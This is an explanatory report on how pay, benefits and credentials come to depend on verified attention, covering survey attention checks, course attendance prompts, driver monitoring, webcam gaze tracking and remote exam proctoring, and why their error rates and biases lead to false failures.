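# Attention checks and engagement conditions on pay, benefits and essential services

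## How access, pay or benefits come to depend on verified engagement

An engagement condition is a rule that gives pay, access or a benefit only to people who show a set amount of attention, activity or use. For example, a research firm pays only the survey participants who read the questions, and a mobile game gives a player an extra life for watching an advertisement to the end. Factories enforced an early version with time clocks. Monitoring tools have since become cheaper and more intrusive, particularly over the last five years, according to *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a workplace surveillance bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

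Attention verification is any procedure that tests whether a person is present and paying attention, such as following their eyes with a camera, requiring them to click a prompt, or logging their keystrokes. It is separate from any condition that makes access, pay or benefits depend on engagement. An employer can track attention without tying pay to it, and a condition can rest on something much cruder, such as a login.

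US student aid is an example of an engagement condition set in law. Under eCFR's *§ 600.2 Definitions*, part of the federal rules on student aid, "academic engagement" means active participation in an activity related to the course. Handing in an assignment, sitting an exam, attending a live class and joining an assigned online discussion all count. Living in college housing does not count, and neither does logging into an online class and doing nothing further. For programmes that count instruction in hours, the college must be able to monitor a student's attendance for 50 minutes out of every 60. Colleges pass these requirements on to staff and students. Mesa Community College's *Academic Participation* tells staff that opening the course website or sending an administrative email is not enough. Nicolet College's *Participation* warns students that the college may recalculate their aid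 for any course they are not participating in, which can mean returning money already paid out.

Engagement conditions matter most when they control access to an essential service, one that a person cannot reasonably go without, such as health care, income, schooling, housing, energy or communications.

### The five steps

Every engagement condition follows roughly the same sequence. A system records a signal, someone turns it into a score and compares the score with a threshold, a consequence follows, and the person may or may not get to appeal. Ana, the survey participant in the following example, is invented, but the platform she uses, Prolific, and its rules are real.

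Ana opens a 12-minute questionnaire that contains two attention checks. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* describes the permitted types. One is an instruction to give a particular answer, such as "Strongly disagree". Another is a nonsensical statement that an attentive person would reject, such as a claim to swim across the Atlantic to work every day. The researcher may not hide the instruction in small print, or test memory or general knowledge. The signal is Ana's clicks and the time she takes.

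Ana's score is the number of checks she fails. It is a measurable proxy for the careful answers the researcher wants. She is tired, and the statements come in long grids that look alike. In two of the grids, she skims the last rows and answers the check as if it were another opinion question, so her score is two. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* acknowledges that such failures are understandable when a check closely resembles the questions around it, and that real people often look for shortcuts.

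The threshold is the value of the proxy at which a person fails. On Prolific one failed check is enough in a study shorter than five minutes, while a longer study requires at least two, so Ana is exactly on the line. There is a separate threshold for speed. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lets researchers turn down participants who finish more than three standard deviations faster than the mean. If the mean is 12 minutes and the standard deviation is 3, the cut-off is 3 minutes, and Ana, who took 11, is safe. (With a standard deviation of 4 minutes the cut-off would be zero and nobody could fail. A threshold can look strict on paper and do nothing.)

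The researcher then rejects Ana's submission and does not pay her. The rejection also counts against her account, and Prolific removes participants who collect too many. The same threshold therefore determines both whether she loses a small fee now and whether she risks losing all future work on the platform.

Ana can appeal. Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?* invites participants to raise an unfair check with the researcher and to open a dispute with the platform's support staff, who can overturn a rejection. If the check had been in tiny print, she could point to a written rule. But her complaint is that she answered everything else with care, and the only guidance supporting it is Prolific's general request that researchers look at each submission as a whole. If her complaint is true, she is a false failure, meaning that she met the purpose of the condition but was recorded as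 failing it. Appealing also takes unpaid time, and many people in her position would not do it over a fee of two pounds.

### What the engagement is for

Ana's clicks served as proof that she had earned something. Records of hours worked serve the same purpose, as does video of a candidate taking an exam. Each is evidence of whether the person did the work, so a doubtful record can in principle be checked against the work itself.

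In services funded by advertising, viewers give their attention instead of money, and the advertiser pays the service. Aileen Nielsen, a researcher in law and technology, argued in Brookings' *How to measure and regulate the attention costs of consumer technology* that people should see this attention as a real cost, and described how companies measure it by how often users click, how long they stay and how often they return. Unlike paid work, viewing leaves no finished product to compare with the activity log. From the advertiser's point of view, a viewer who looks away has given less attention than they owed for the service.

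Engagement can also be evidence that a person still needs or uses a benefit. Student aid is the clearest example, since the public is paying for an education and wants to know that the student is getting one. But inactivity is hard to interpret, because the log looks the same for a student who enrolled only to collect the money and one who has fallen seriously ill and may need help more than before.

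The purposes can overlap. An hour of monitored online instruction counts towards a student's certificate and is also evidence that the aid is in use. It still helps to distinguish the purposes, because a measurement that is good enough for one may be useless for another. Click counts can price advertising tolerably well because errors about individual viewers tend to average out over millions of views, but those same errors would make click counts a terrible basis for stopping one person's income.

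### The case for and against

People who impose these conditions usually have a real problem to solve. Paid studies attract fraud. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) warns that bad actors almost always seek out studies that offer compensation, and recommends attention checks as one defence. A researcher who pays everyone risks spending the budget on bots and collecting worthless data. Fairness to others is another reason for the conditions. Someone who worked the full shift, or sat the exam without help, has a legitimate complaint if a person who did neither gets the same wage or certificate. Services that ask for attention instead of money are also open to people who have little money. Even Nielsen, who wants to tax or label technology's demands on attention, grants that digital products enrich people's lives and were essential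 to work, schooling and social life during the pandemic.

One objection to verification is that it requires watching people, sometimes very closely. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, some workplaces use webcams to capture eye movements, body shifts and facial expressions and judge from them whether staff are attentive. The committee's analysis starts from the view that nobody should have to trade privacy for a job, goods or services. Local government employers replied that a loosely worded ban could cover key fobs and security cameras. Verification also wrongly excludes some people. The same Northeastern University guidance that recommends attention checks cautions that thresholds aimed at bad actors can reject real responses and skew the sample. The last objection is to the demand on people's time. Nielsen fears that people will lose "de facto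 ownership of our own attention" through many small intrusions. An engagement condition makes the intrusion compulsory, because people who do the work or need the benefit must also be seen engaging, at a time and in a form the system can record.

### Four questions to ask of any condition

Neither case wins in general. Much depends on the details of the particular condition, and four questions bring most of them out.

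A proxy for engagement may not match the quality it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains why. Qualities such as attentiveness or diligence are constructs, which nobody can observe directly. An organisation has to infer them from things it can observe, and people are harmed when the assumptions behind the inference fail. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of using past salary to measure the quality of an employee, and notes that the inference is easy to overlook when predicted clicks are used to infer attention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem "proxy-construct mismatch" and gives the example of using hospital readmissions to measure quality of care. Rule-makers can reduce the mismatch by rejecting the signal that is easiest to collect. US regulators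 did so when they ruled that logging in was not enough by itself, and Prolific did so when it barred researchers from rejecting people for being slow, on the ground that reading speeds vary.

*Recital 58* of the EU AI Act explains why legislators treat certain uses of AI as high-risk. It describes essential services and benefits as those people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. It covers health care, social security and housing assistance, and also mentions electricity and telecommunications. The recital adds that people who receive public assistance typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority that grants it. By that reasoning, a system can harm people even if it doesn't make the final decision. *Essential Services*, a European Commission guide to the Act, gives the example of software that only flags a benefit application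 for a human to investigate. The Commission classes it as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay or suspension.

Whether a person can refuse an engagement condition depends on their outside option, which is the best alternative they have if they refuse. Ana can close the survey and lose very little. A warehouse worker who objects to a scanner that logs every pause has to find another job, and a person whose only income is a public benefit may have no alternative at all. All three may have clicked "I agree", so consent alone is weak evidence that a person was free to refuse.

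Prolific divides the loss from an error between researcher and participant according to its cause. If a participant scores badly on a measure internal to the study, the researcher may discard the data but must still pay. If a participant misunderstands the instructions, the researcher must offer a second try and may not reject the submission afterwards, and the comprehension test must come at the start, before the participant has put in much time. If the technology breaks, the participant gets no compensation for the fault but keeps a clean record. The participant bears the whole loss only for failed attention checks and a few similar faults. Who bears the loss probably deserves more weight than it usually gets, because an organisation that loses nothing when it wrongly fails someone has little reason to look for such mistakes.

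### Driver monitoring, where attention is the point

Cars are a useful contrast because safe driving itself requires attention. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU has had to include a system that warns distracted drivers (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2023) summarises the technical rules. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn drivers who look down, towards where a phone would be, for more than 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds, the limit is 6 seconds.

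The in-vehicle system only warns the driver, who can switch it off. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires the data to stay inside a closed loop in the vehicle, bars third parties from accessing them, and requires the system to delete them immediately after processing. An employer or a benefits office could not run an engagement condition under those rules, because it needs a record to act on. ntv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reported that even data protection advocates were satisfied, though the beeping annoyed testers. It is less clear how many crashes the warnings will prevent. The Department for Transport thought the overall impact was difficult to establish.

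Tesla goes further and makes access depend on attention. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature steers the car while the driver watches the road and a cabin camera monitors the driver. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a driver who ignores several warnings gets a "strikeout" and loses the feature for the rest of the trip. Five strikeouts lead to a week's suspension, but each one expires after three and a half days if no other follows. This engagement condition is mild, because a suspended driver can still drive and the car's active safety features stay on. However, the customer bears the consequences of the monitor's mistakes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* says the monitor may alert an attentive driver or miss an inattentive one, and InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* reported that the company continues billing during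 a suspension.

Drivers can learn to satisfy an attention check without paying more attention. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, describes a study of 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. At the time, the car monitored attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with the automation running, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings. In about half of those cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough for the sensor. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64 percent. Over the same weeks, the drivers more often looked away from the road and had both hands off the wheel around the time of each warning.

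## How attention and activity are measured, and how often the measure is wrong

Other ways of measuring attention share the steering-wheel sensor's weakness. They record a proxy, such as a click or the position of a pupil, so some inattentive people pass and some attentive people fail. How often each error happens depends on the signal and the threshold. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the people checked were inattentive.

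### Timers and presence signals

The simplest systems measure time. A survey platform records when a participant opens and submits a questionnaire. A course website logs sign-ins and sign-outs, and a workplace chat program may switch an employee's status to "away" after a few minutes without input. The score is a number of minutes, or the share of the day an employee's status was "available".

A long duration is weak evidence of attention, because a lecture can play to an empty room. A very short one is stronger evidence of inattention, since nobody can read forty questions in twenty seconds. Prolific, the survey platform in Ana's example, flags submissions with completion times unrealistically far below a study's median, and sometimes rejects them automatically.

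Some people who answer quickly are still paying attention. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a study of how people reason about moral and factual decisions, kept one participant whom the quality software had flagged for speed, because that person's answers were coherent and on topic. Prolific does not let researchers reject people for being slow, but a study can still time out, and the participant then has to take it up with the researcher. Slow readers and people who use screen readers are probably the most likely to run into such limits. Presence indicators are hardest on people whose work takes them away from the device, for instance to a meeting or a filing cabinet.

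### Keyboard and mouse counts

Monitoring software on a work computer can count keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements in fixed intervals, often a few minutes long. One common score is the share of the interval that contains any input. If the software finds input in 240 of the 600 seconds in a ten-minute interval, the activity score is 40 percent. The software records a stretch with no input as idle time.

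Counts of keyboard and mouse activity are only loosely related to work done. An employee who thinks for five minutes and then writes one good sentence scores lower than a colleague who scrolls up and down a page, and a device that moves the mouse can outscore both. People whose jobs involve phone calls, long documents or notes on paper tend to fail, and so can someone who dictates because typing hurts. A threshold that suits a data-entry clerk would fail a social worker on a long call, even if both had worked without a break.

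### Attention checks in paid surveys

A prompt is a request to do something, and the system records whether the person did it. In a survey, it is usually a question with one acceptable answer, like the two that cost Ana her payment.

Several of Prolific's current rules are meant to protect attentive people from badly written checks. A check that uses a nonsensical statement must have a scale with no neutral midpoint, and both "Disagree" and "Strongly disagree" must count as passes. Checks must not test general knowledge, such as the claim that the 1980 Olympics took place in Berlin, which an attentive person might not know to be false. A check is also unsuitable if a participant could justify an unexpected answer. Prolific says a participant who wins a dispute gets the money and keeps a clean record. One who loses needs new evidence to go any further, and may not receive a separate notice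 of the decision.

These protections also let some inattentive participants get paid. Someone who clicks at random on a four-point scale passes each nonsensical statement half the time, because two of the four options count as a pass. If the survey has two such checks and the researcher can reject only those who fail both, three in four random clickers get paid. An instruction to choose one particular answer on a five-point scale works better, because a random clicker fails one such check 80 percent of the time and two 64 percent of the time. Prolific also warns that experienced survey takers elsewhere may know how to pass a check without reading everything.

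Attentive people can fail a check by misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes a check that appears to ask for the respondent's favourite colour, but whose instructions say to select both red and green regardless, so someone who honestly answers "blue" fails. The paper argues that researchers should treat any check as an imperfect measurement and model its errors, because the people who pass may not be representative of those who were attentive.

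Failure rates vary widely from one check to another. In slides published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023), between 1.1 and 5.2 percent of respondents failed, depending on which of four checks they saw. The polling firm Morning Consult included many kinds of check in one survey and found failure rates from under 1 percent to well over 50 percent. Since the same people were answering, much of that range must come from the questions.

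The polling firm YouGov found that removing a line break from an attention check raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points, possibly because the break had pushed part of the question off small screens. In that survey, 61 percent of respondents used a phone, and phone users tend to be younger, poorer or less educated than people who answer on a computer. If screen size explains the difference, the line break would have made those groups more likely to fail.

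In *Checking the Checkers* (2024), Gordon and Cozzolino tested whether attention checks track attention. They reported that every type of check was strongly related to specific measures of attention, but that the most common type had "shockingly low discriminability" between people with high and low attention. Gordon works for Prolific, which recommends checks to its customers, so he had little incentive to exaggerate the problem.

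The best way to find out what a failed attention check means is to read the person's other answers, as *The Behavioural Reflection Test* did. Its software flagged 41 people on an item that told them which answer to choose. Of these, 33 had left the item blank, apparently because the survey did not require an answer. The other 8 had chosen a wrong answer, but all 8 had written substantive, relevant responses elsewhere and completed a separate reasoning test coherently. The study kept all 41 participants, whereas a platform that withheld pay from everyone flagged would have paid none of them.

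### Polls and codes in compulsory courses

American accountants must keep taking courses to keep their licences, and course providers must be able to show that the accountants attended. The National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publish the standards for these courses. *NASBA/AICPA Approve Revisions to the Statement on Standards for CPE* (Scruggs, 2026) announced a new version in May 2026. New courses must follow it from March 2027, while NASBA gives courses that existed before August 2026 until November 2028 to comply.

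If a provider verifies attendance with on-screen prompts, NASBA requires at least three per 50-minute credit, at times the participant cannot predict. The prompts need not relate to the course subject. A participant's own statement that they attended is not enough.

New York lawyers often prove attendance at continuing legal education (CLE) events with codes. NYU Law's *CLE Attendance Verification Procedure for Zoom Events* tells organisers to announce code words during the event and not to reveal how many there will be, so that nobody can leave after the last one. The lawyer copies the codes onto a form, and one NYU Law version says that a lawyer who leaves out the code will get no credit.

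In both professions the score is a count of responses, and the threshold can be stricter or looser than it looks. According to *What are the requirements to earn CPE credits?*, a 2024 help page from the Institute of Internal Auditors, participants must respond to at least 75 percent of the questions, and nobody will check whether the answers are correct. With four questions, a participant can miss one. Suppose an attentive person has a 1 percent chance of accidentally missing any one question. If the organisers required all four responses, 3.9 percent of attentive people would lose the credit. Allowing one miss cuts that to 0.06 percent, provided that one accident does not make another more likely.

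Someone can answer every poll while doing their email. NASBA's *Active Participation Monitoring Mechanism*, guidance on the earlier standards, allowed one person to answer for a small group watching together in a conference room, as long as a facilitator vouched for the others. Attentive people miss prompts when a connection drops or an office firewall blocks the poll window. A short time limit is also harder for people who use a screen reader or cannot move a mouse quickly.

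The profession does not treat all learning this way. AICPA and NASBA's *Proposed Statements on Standards for Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Programs* (2025), the draft that preceded the new version, asked only people who study alone to show what they had learned, by scoring at least 70 percent on a test with five questions per credit. For a course in a physical room, it accepted a sign-in sheet that also recorded departures and long breaks. An accountant who daydreamed through a day-long in-person course would therefore get full credit, while one who took careful notes at home could lose credit because their browser froze.

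### Webcams

With a webcam, face detection records whether there is a face in the picture, head-pose estimation records which way the head is pointing, and gaze estimation records where on the screen the eyes are looking. Software usually turns these signals into a score by counting, for example, the share of video frames that contain a face or the seconds the gaze spent off the screen.

Face detection and head pose are crude measures of attention, because a person can face the camera while thinking about something else, or turn away to write down what the lecturer said. Gaze estimation is more promising. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* explains how it works in WebGazer, a free program popular with researchers. WebGazer locates the face and pupils in the webcam picture and converts their position into a point on the screen. It learns the conversion for each person from their mouse clicks,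 because people usually look at what they click on. Laboratory trackers instead shine near-infrared light at the eye and use its reflection from the cornea, which an ordinary webcam cannot do.

In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested Chiasm, a tracker sold by a company they co-founded, on 505 people using their own computers. Participants looked at pulsating dots in known positions, and the tracker's estimates were off by an average of 2.39 cm, or about 2.3 degrees of visual angle for someone sitting 60 cm from the screen. They then repeated the task with dots that did not pulsate, and again after a three-minute game that encouraged them to move their heads. A separate group of 101 people did the same tasks with another tracker, WebGazer.

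| Average error in cm | Chiasm, no glasses | Chiasm, glasses | WebGazer, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsating dots, just after calibration | 2.36 | 2.90 | 4.51 |
| Still dots | 3.11 | 4.06 | 5.62 |
| Still dots, after the game | 3.73 | 4.95 | 6.18 |

Some of the increase may not come from the tracker. Belopolsky and Perdreau suggest that still dots hold people's gaze less well, so some people may not have been looking at them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use gaze to enforce attention, because even in a validation study a wandering eye and a measurement error look the same.

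Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023), in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, got a webcam's error down to 1.4 degrees under controlled conditions. In a national sample of people at their own computers, *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) put WebGazer's median error at 3.72 degrees, against 0.76 in the laboratory. Errors in individual video frames can also be much larger than the average. *A Study on Performance Enhancement of a Webcam-Based Real-Time Eye-Tracking System* (2026) reports that its system's mean error was 204 pixels, but in the worst 5 percent of frames the error was about 745 pixels or more, over a third of the width of a common 1,920-pixel screen.

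With errors of this size, a tracker can usually tell which side of a laptop screen someone is looking at, but not which line they are reading. It is least reliable at the edges of the screen, the boundary that a rule against looking away depends on. Belopolsky and Perdreau found that estimates near the edges leaned towards the centre, so a glance at a phone propped beside the screen could register as a glance at the screen. Scatter in the estimates produces the opposite mistake, recording someone as looking away when they are looking at the screen. In *Human versus Computer Vision*, 16.4 percent of the estimates fell outside the image on display, and there is no way to know how many of those were real glances away.

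The people most likely to fail are those for whom the tracker works badly. In the Chiasm study, the tracker was less accurate for people who wore glasses, had less open eyes or used external monitors, and slightly less accurate for men than for women. Age and region of residence made no reliable difference, but region is a poor stand-in for skin tone, which studies of exam software have examined more directly.

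### From gaze to attention

Even a perfect gaze tracker could not show whether someone is paying attention, because people can look straight at a page without taking it in. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to detect these lapses. Learners' minds wander for roughly 30 percent of study time. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026) calls mind wandering a "hidden cognitive state", often with no clear behavioural sign. No behaviour or brain signal identifies it with certainty, so researchers have to interrupt people and ask, or rely on them to notice and report their own lapses. Detectors trained on those reports reproduce the errors in them.

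Gaze carries some information about attention. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* cites an experiment in which WebGazer recordings of people reading online predicted both mind wandering and comprehension errors. But the usual measure of success, the percentage of correct answers, can make a detector look better than it is. Bodonhelyi and colleagues used one collection of home gaze recordings with 1,410 samples, 435 of them from moments of mind wandering. A program that always answered "attentive" would be right 69 percent of the time and detect nothing. For this reason the review relies mainly on a score that combines the share of episodes a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It also criticises studies that trained and tested their software on the same participants, which makes the software look more accurate than it would be with new people.

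Attention is also an imperfect measure of the result it is meant to produce. According to Bodonhelyi and colleagues, mind wandering accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in learning outcomes, so even a flawless detector would leave about 93 percent unexplained. A college that wants to know whether students have learned the material would do much better to ask them questions about it.

### Location and timestamped photos

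Some conditions require a person to be in a particular place. A phone estimates its position from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, and an app checks whether that position is inside a boundary drawn around the site. The score may be a yes or no, or the number of minutes spent inside. When a photo is required, the app stores it with the time and often the location, and a person or a program checks that it shows the right thing and was taken within the permitted time.

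Both methods record where the phone was, so a worker can leave it in a locker and go home, or hand it to a colleague. A photo of a clean kitchen at 9:00 does not show who cleaned it. Most false failures come from the technology and the surroundings. Position estimates drift indoors and between tall buildings. If a position can be off by 40 metres, a boundary drawn 25 metres from the front desk will sometimes reject the receptionist sitting there. People with old phones, weak batteries or patchy data connections miss upload deadlines, and someone without a smartphone cannot comply.

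### Why most flags can be wrong

An organisation can't judge how much to trust a flag from the test's error rate alone. If 20 of 1,000 people are inattentive, a test that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly fails 5 percent of everyone else will flag 18 inattentive people and 49 attentive ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attentive | 49 | 931 | 980 |
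| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 people flagged, 18 were inattentive, so only 27 percent of the flags are correct. The test looks good by most other standards. It classifies 94.9 percent of people correctly, which a vendor could truthfully advertise, although passing everybody without testing them would be correct for 98 percent. Most flags are wrong because attentive people outnumber inattentive people by 49 to 1, so the small share of attentive people who are flagged outnumber the inattentive people who are flagged, even though the test catches nearly all of the inattentive group.

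In general, if a fraction *b* of people are inattentive, the test catches a fraction *c* of them and wrongly fails a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 200 of the 1,000 people had been inattentive, the same test, with the same error rates, would have produced 180 right flags and 40 wrong ones, so 82 percent of the flags would have been right. For 90 percent of flags to be right with only 20 inattentive people, the test could wrongly fail no more than 2 of the 980 others, an error rate of about 0.2 percent.

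Prolific reports that its detector of AI-written answers catches about four in five of them and wrongly flags 0.6 percent of genuine ones, and that 98.7 percent of its flags are correct. Those figures are consistent only if somewhat more than a third of the answers in the test were AI-written. That is a reasonable way to test a detector, but a researcher whose participants are mostly honest should expect a smaller share of the flags to be correct. With 20 AI-written submissions among 1,000, the detector would find 16 and wrongly flag about 6, so about 73 percent of its flags would be correct and the rest would fall on honest participants.

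### Repeated checks

People often face the same check many times. If each check wrongly fails an attentive person 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of passing 50 checks is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.605. About 39 percent of attentive people would therefore fail at least once. At three prompts per credit, an accountant would reach 50 prompts after about 14 hours of courses.

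A 1 percent error rate is therefore far too high if a single failure has a serious consequence. The usual remedy is to require more than one failure, as Prolific does in longer studies. This works very well when errors are independent. In the example of 1,000 people, counting only those who fail both of two checks would cut the false failures from 49 to about 2, while still catching 16 of the 20 inattentive people.

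But errors are often not independent. Glasses made the Chiasm tracker less accurate in every round of the study, and a person with a bad connection this morning will probably have one this afternoon. If the 49 people who wrongly failed the first check did so for a lasting reason, they will fail the second one too, and the two-failure rule will not protect any of them.

The average error rate does not show whether errors are spread across many people or concentrated on a few. If 1,000 attentive people each take 50 checks with an error rate of 1 percent, there will be about 500 false failures. If the errors are independent, they will fall on about 395 people, most of whom fail only once. But all 500 could instead fall on 20 people who each fail about 25 checks. If the organisation removes anyone who fails five times, it would probably remove nobody in the first case but almost certainly remove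 all 20 in the second. Their records would look like proof of persistent inattention.

Failed attention checks cluster in the same people. In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, 812 people took a survey with six attention checks, and 44 percent missed at least one. If everyone had been equally likely to fail and the failures had been independent, about 10 percent would have missed two or more. The actual figure was 25 percent. Many of those people were surely careless, but attentive people who repeatedly failed the same kind of question would produce the same pattern, and the number of failures alone cannot distinguish the two groups.

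Repeating the test does not help someone who fails it for a lasting reason, such as glasses that interfere with the tracker. That person needs another way to show that they took part, for example by talking with a supervisor or answering a few questions about the material.

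## Online exams watched by camera and gaze tracking

A remotely supervised exam combines several of these measurements. The software may check the candidate's face, record the room, follow head and eye movements and analyse typing. It often then scores the session, and a reviewer uses the score to decide how closely to look. Examiners monitor attention to check that the right person answered the questions without help. The camera replaces the invigilator, or proctor, who would otherwise walk around the room.

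### From the identity check to the decision

At Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, students began by holding an identity card next to their face, so that a live proctor or a program could compare the two. They then turned the camera to show their surroundings, a step called a room scan. Other students taking the test could see the scan, according to *Test integrity in the remote learning era*, a guide for schools by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

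Once the exam starts, the software usually blocks the internet and unapproved programs, and it may keep checking the candidate's identity. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered Examplify, the exam software most used by US law schools. They found that it could photograph candidates at random intervals, without telling them, and compare each photo with the one taken at the start.

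The software then turns the recordings into flags and a score. Proctorio, a widely used program, gives each student a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 35 or less is low and 60 or more is high, and the teacher can change how much each behaviour counts. Part of the calculation compares the student with the group average, so a student can look suspicious just by differing from the others.

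A person then reviews the flags. On the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home to prove their English, proctors watch the recording after the exam. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Duolingo built to help them. The tool plots the direction of the candidate's gaze in each video frame as a dot. A proctor who notices an odd glance can select the dots around it and jump to every other moment when the candidate looked the same way. Many glances at one spot beside the screen might mean there are notes there. But Shih and colleagues warn that the plot alone cannot show that someone looked away from the screen, because the software doesn't know where the screen is in relation to the camera. People also look at arbitrary spots while they think.

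Finally, someone decides what happens to the score. Duolingo's proctors make the final decision on whether a candidate broke the rules. At a university, the instructor typically receives a report and chooses whether to accuse the student.

A wrong decision can be far more serious than the loss of Ana's survey fee. In US law schools, a single final exam usually makes up at least 85 percent of the course grade, and a finding of cheating there or in the licensing exam can keep a person out of the profession, perhaps permanently. English tests can affect where someone is allowed to live. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) lists deportation and imprisonment among the possible consequences of security breaches in high-stakes exams. Candidates can refuse the software, but a law student who does so cannot become a lawyer, so Burgess and colleagues say this is not a real choice.

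### Who gets flagged

The best-known study of bias in exam software, *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), is now mostly of historical interest because it tested a version of Respondus Monitor from autumn 2020. Yoder-Himes and colleagues collected the software's reports on about 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville and used photographs to sort the students by skin tone.

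| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Exam time under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

Black students also received significantly more flags than white students. Overall, men and women did not differ on most measures, but women with darker skin were 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as women with lighter skin. The darker group included only 24 women, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

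Cheating did not explain the pattern. The researchers watched the videos of 298 students and saw possible cheating by 12, none of them Black. The software gave 8 of those 12 its lowest priority for review and only 2 its highest. Of all students, 13 percent got the highest priority, so those who appeared to be cheating were hardly more likely to get it than anyone else, though 12 cases are too few to be sure. Students with darker and medium skin were more often lit from behind or from the side, which may account for some of the gap. Proctoring companies advise students with darker skin to use extra lighting, which makes those students responsible for fixing the fault.

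The study did not establish how many students were harmed by the flags, because the researchers collected no information on whether instructors acted on them. In the cheating cases instructors formally reported, the software had served as supporting evidence only three times.

Matching a face to a particular person is harder than detecting that a face is present. Burgess and colleagues tested Examplify's face-matching model on four public collections of photographs. On average it failed to match two pictures of the same person 11.5 percent of the time, but the rate ranged from 0.66 percent in one collection to 22 percent in another. Racial gaps also varied. In the largest collection the model failed for 20 percent of pictures of Black people and 13 percent of pictures of white people, while in a collection of government photographs it failed slightly more often for white people, at about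 1 percent. A vendor could therefore quote a low error rate that is a poor guide to how often the model fails for a student in a dim bedroom.

Loosening the match does not solve the problem. Another model in the same tests rejected the right person at most 4.1 percent of the time, but it accepted the wrong person between 42 and 83 percent of the time, so an exam board that used it would let in many impostors.

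### Whether it catches cheats

People might put up with some false alarms if the software caught people who cheat. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) reports a direct test of this at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students sat a mock exam. Six were told to cheat by any technical means they could think of, five to act nervously but answer honestly, and 19 to behave normally.

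Proctorio flagged none of the six students who cheated. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated caught one of the six and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The researchers, who knew who had cheated, then adjusted Proctorio's settings to try to expose each cheater, but no setting worked for three of them.

Six students is a small sample. If the software could catch a third of such students, it would still miss all six about 9 percent of the time. These six were also unusually skilled and could plan together. The reviewers' notes suggest that a nervous first-year with a phone under the desk might also get away with it, though the result itself doesn't show this. Laptop cameras showed nothing below the chest. Room scans were often too fast and blurry to be useful, or missed the desk. Reviewers found whole recordings so boring that they all ended up clicking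 on the moments the software had highlighted, which made them likely to miss whatever the software had missed.

Burgess and colleagues examined the four exam-monitoring programs that served over 93 percent of the law schools they surveyed and every remote state bar exam. They found that students could easily bypass all of the anti-cheating measures. Some attacks needed programming skill, but a student can pay someone who has it.

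### What human reviewers do with a false alarm

Companies usually answer worries about false flags by pointing out that a human makes the decision. In 2025, Belzak and colleagues at Duolingo tested whether human reviewers catch false flags. One of the company's AI models flags "copy-typing", a typing rhythm that suggests someone is transcribing a text instead of composing it. The researchers added fake copy-typing alerts to 170 real sessions whose candidates had already passed every check. Proctors reviewed these sessions as part of their normal work and should have rejected every alert.

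The proctors rejected half of the alerts. Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines. The old guidelines listed irregular typing as a sign that could confirm an alert, which was circular because the alert was about typing. The new guidelines told proctors to look for an external resource and to reject any alert without suspicious behaviour on the video. In a second round, with 170 different sessions, proctors rejected 71 percent of the alerts.

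| Fake alerts rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French candidates | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese candidates | 18% | 71% |
| Indian candidates | 40% | 58% |
| All candidates | 50% | 71% |

Each national group had between 15 and 30 people, so the percentages are rough. Even so, it is alarming that under the original guidelines (first column), proctors upheld about four in five of the accusations that the researchers had invented against Chinese candidates.

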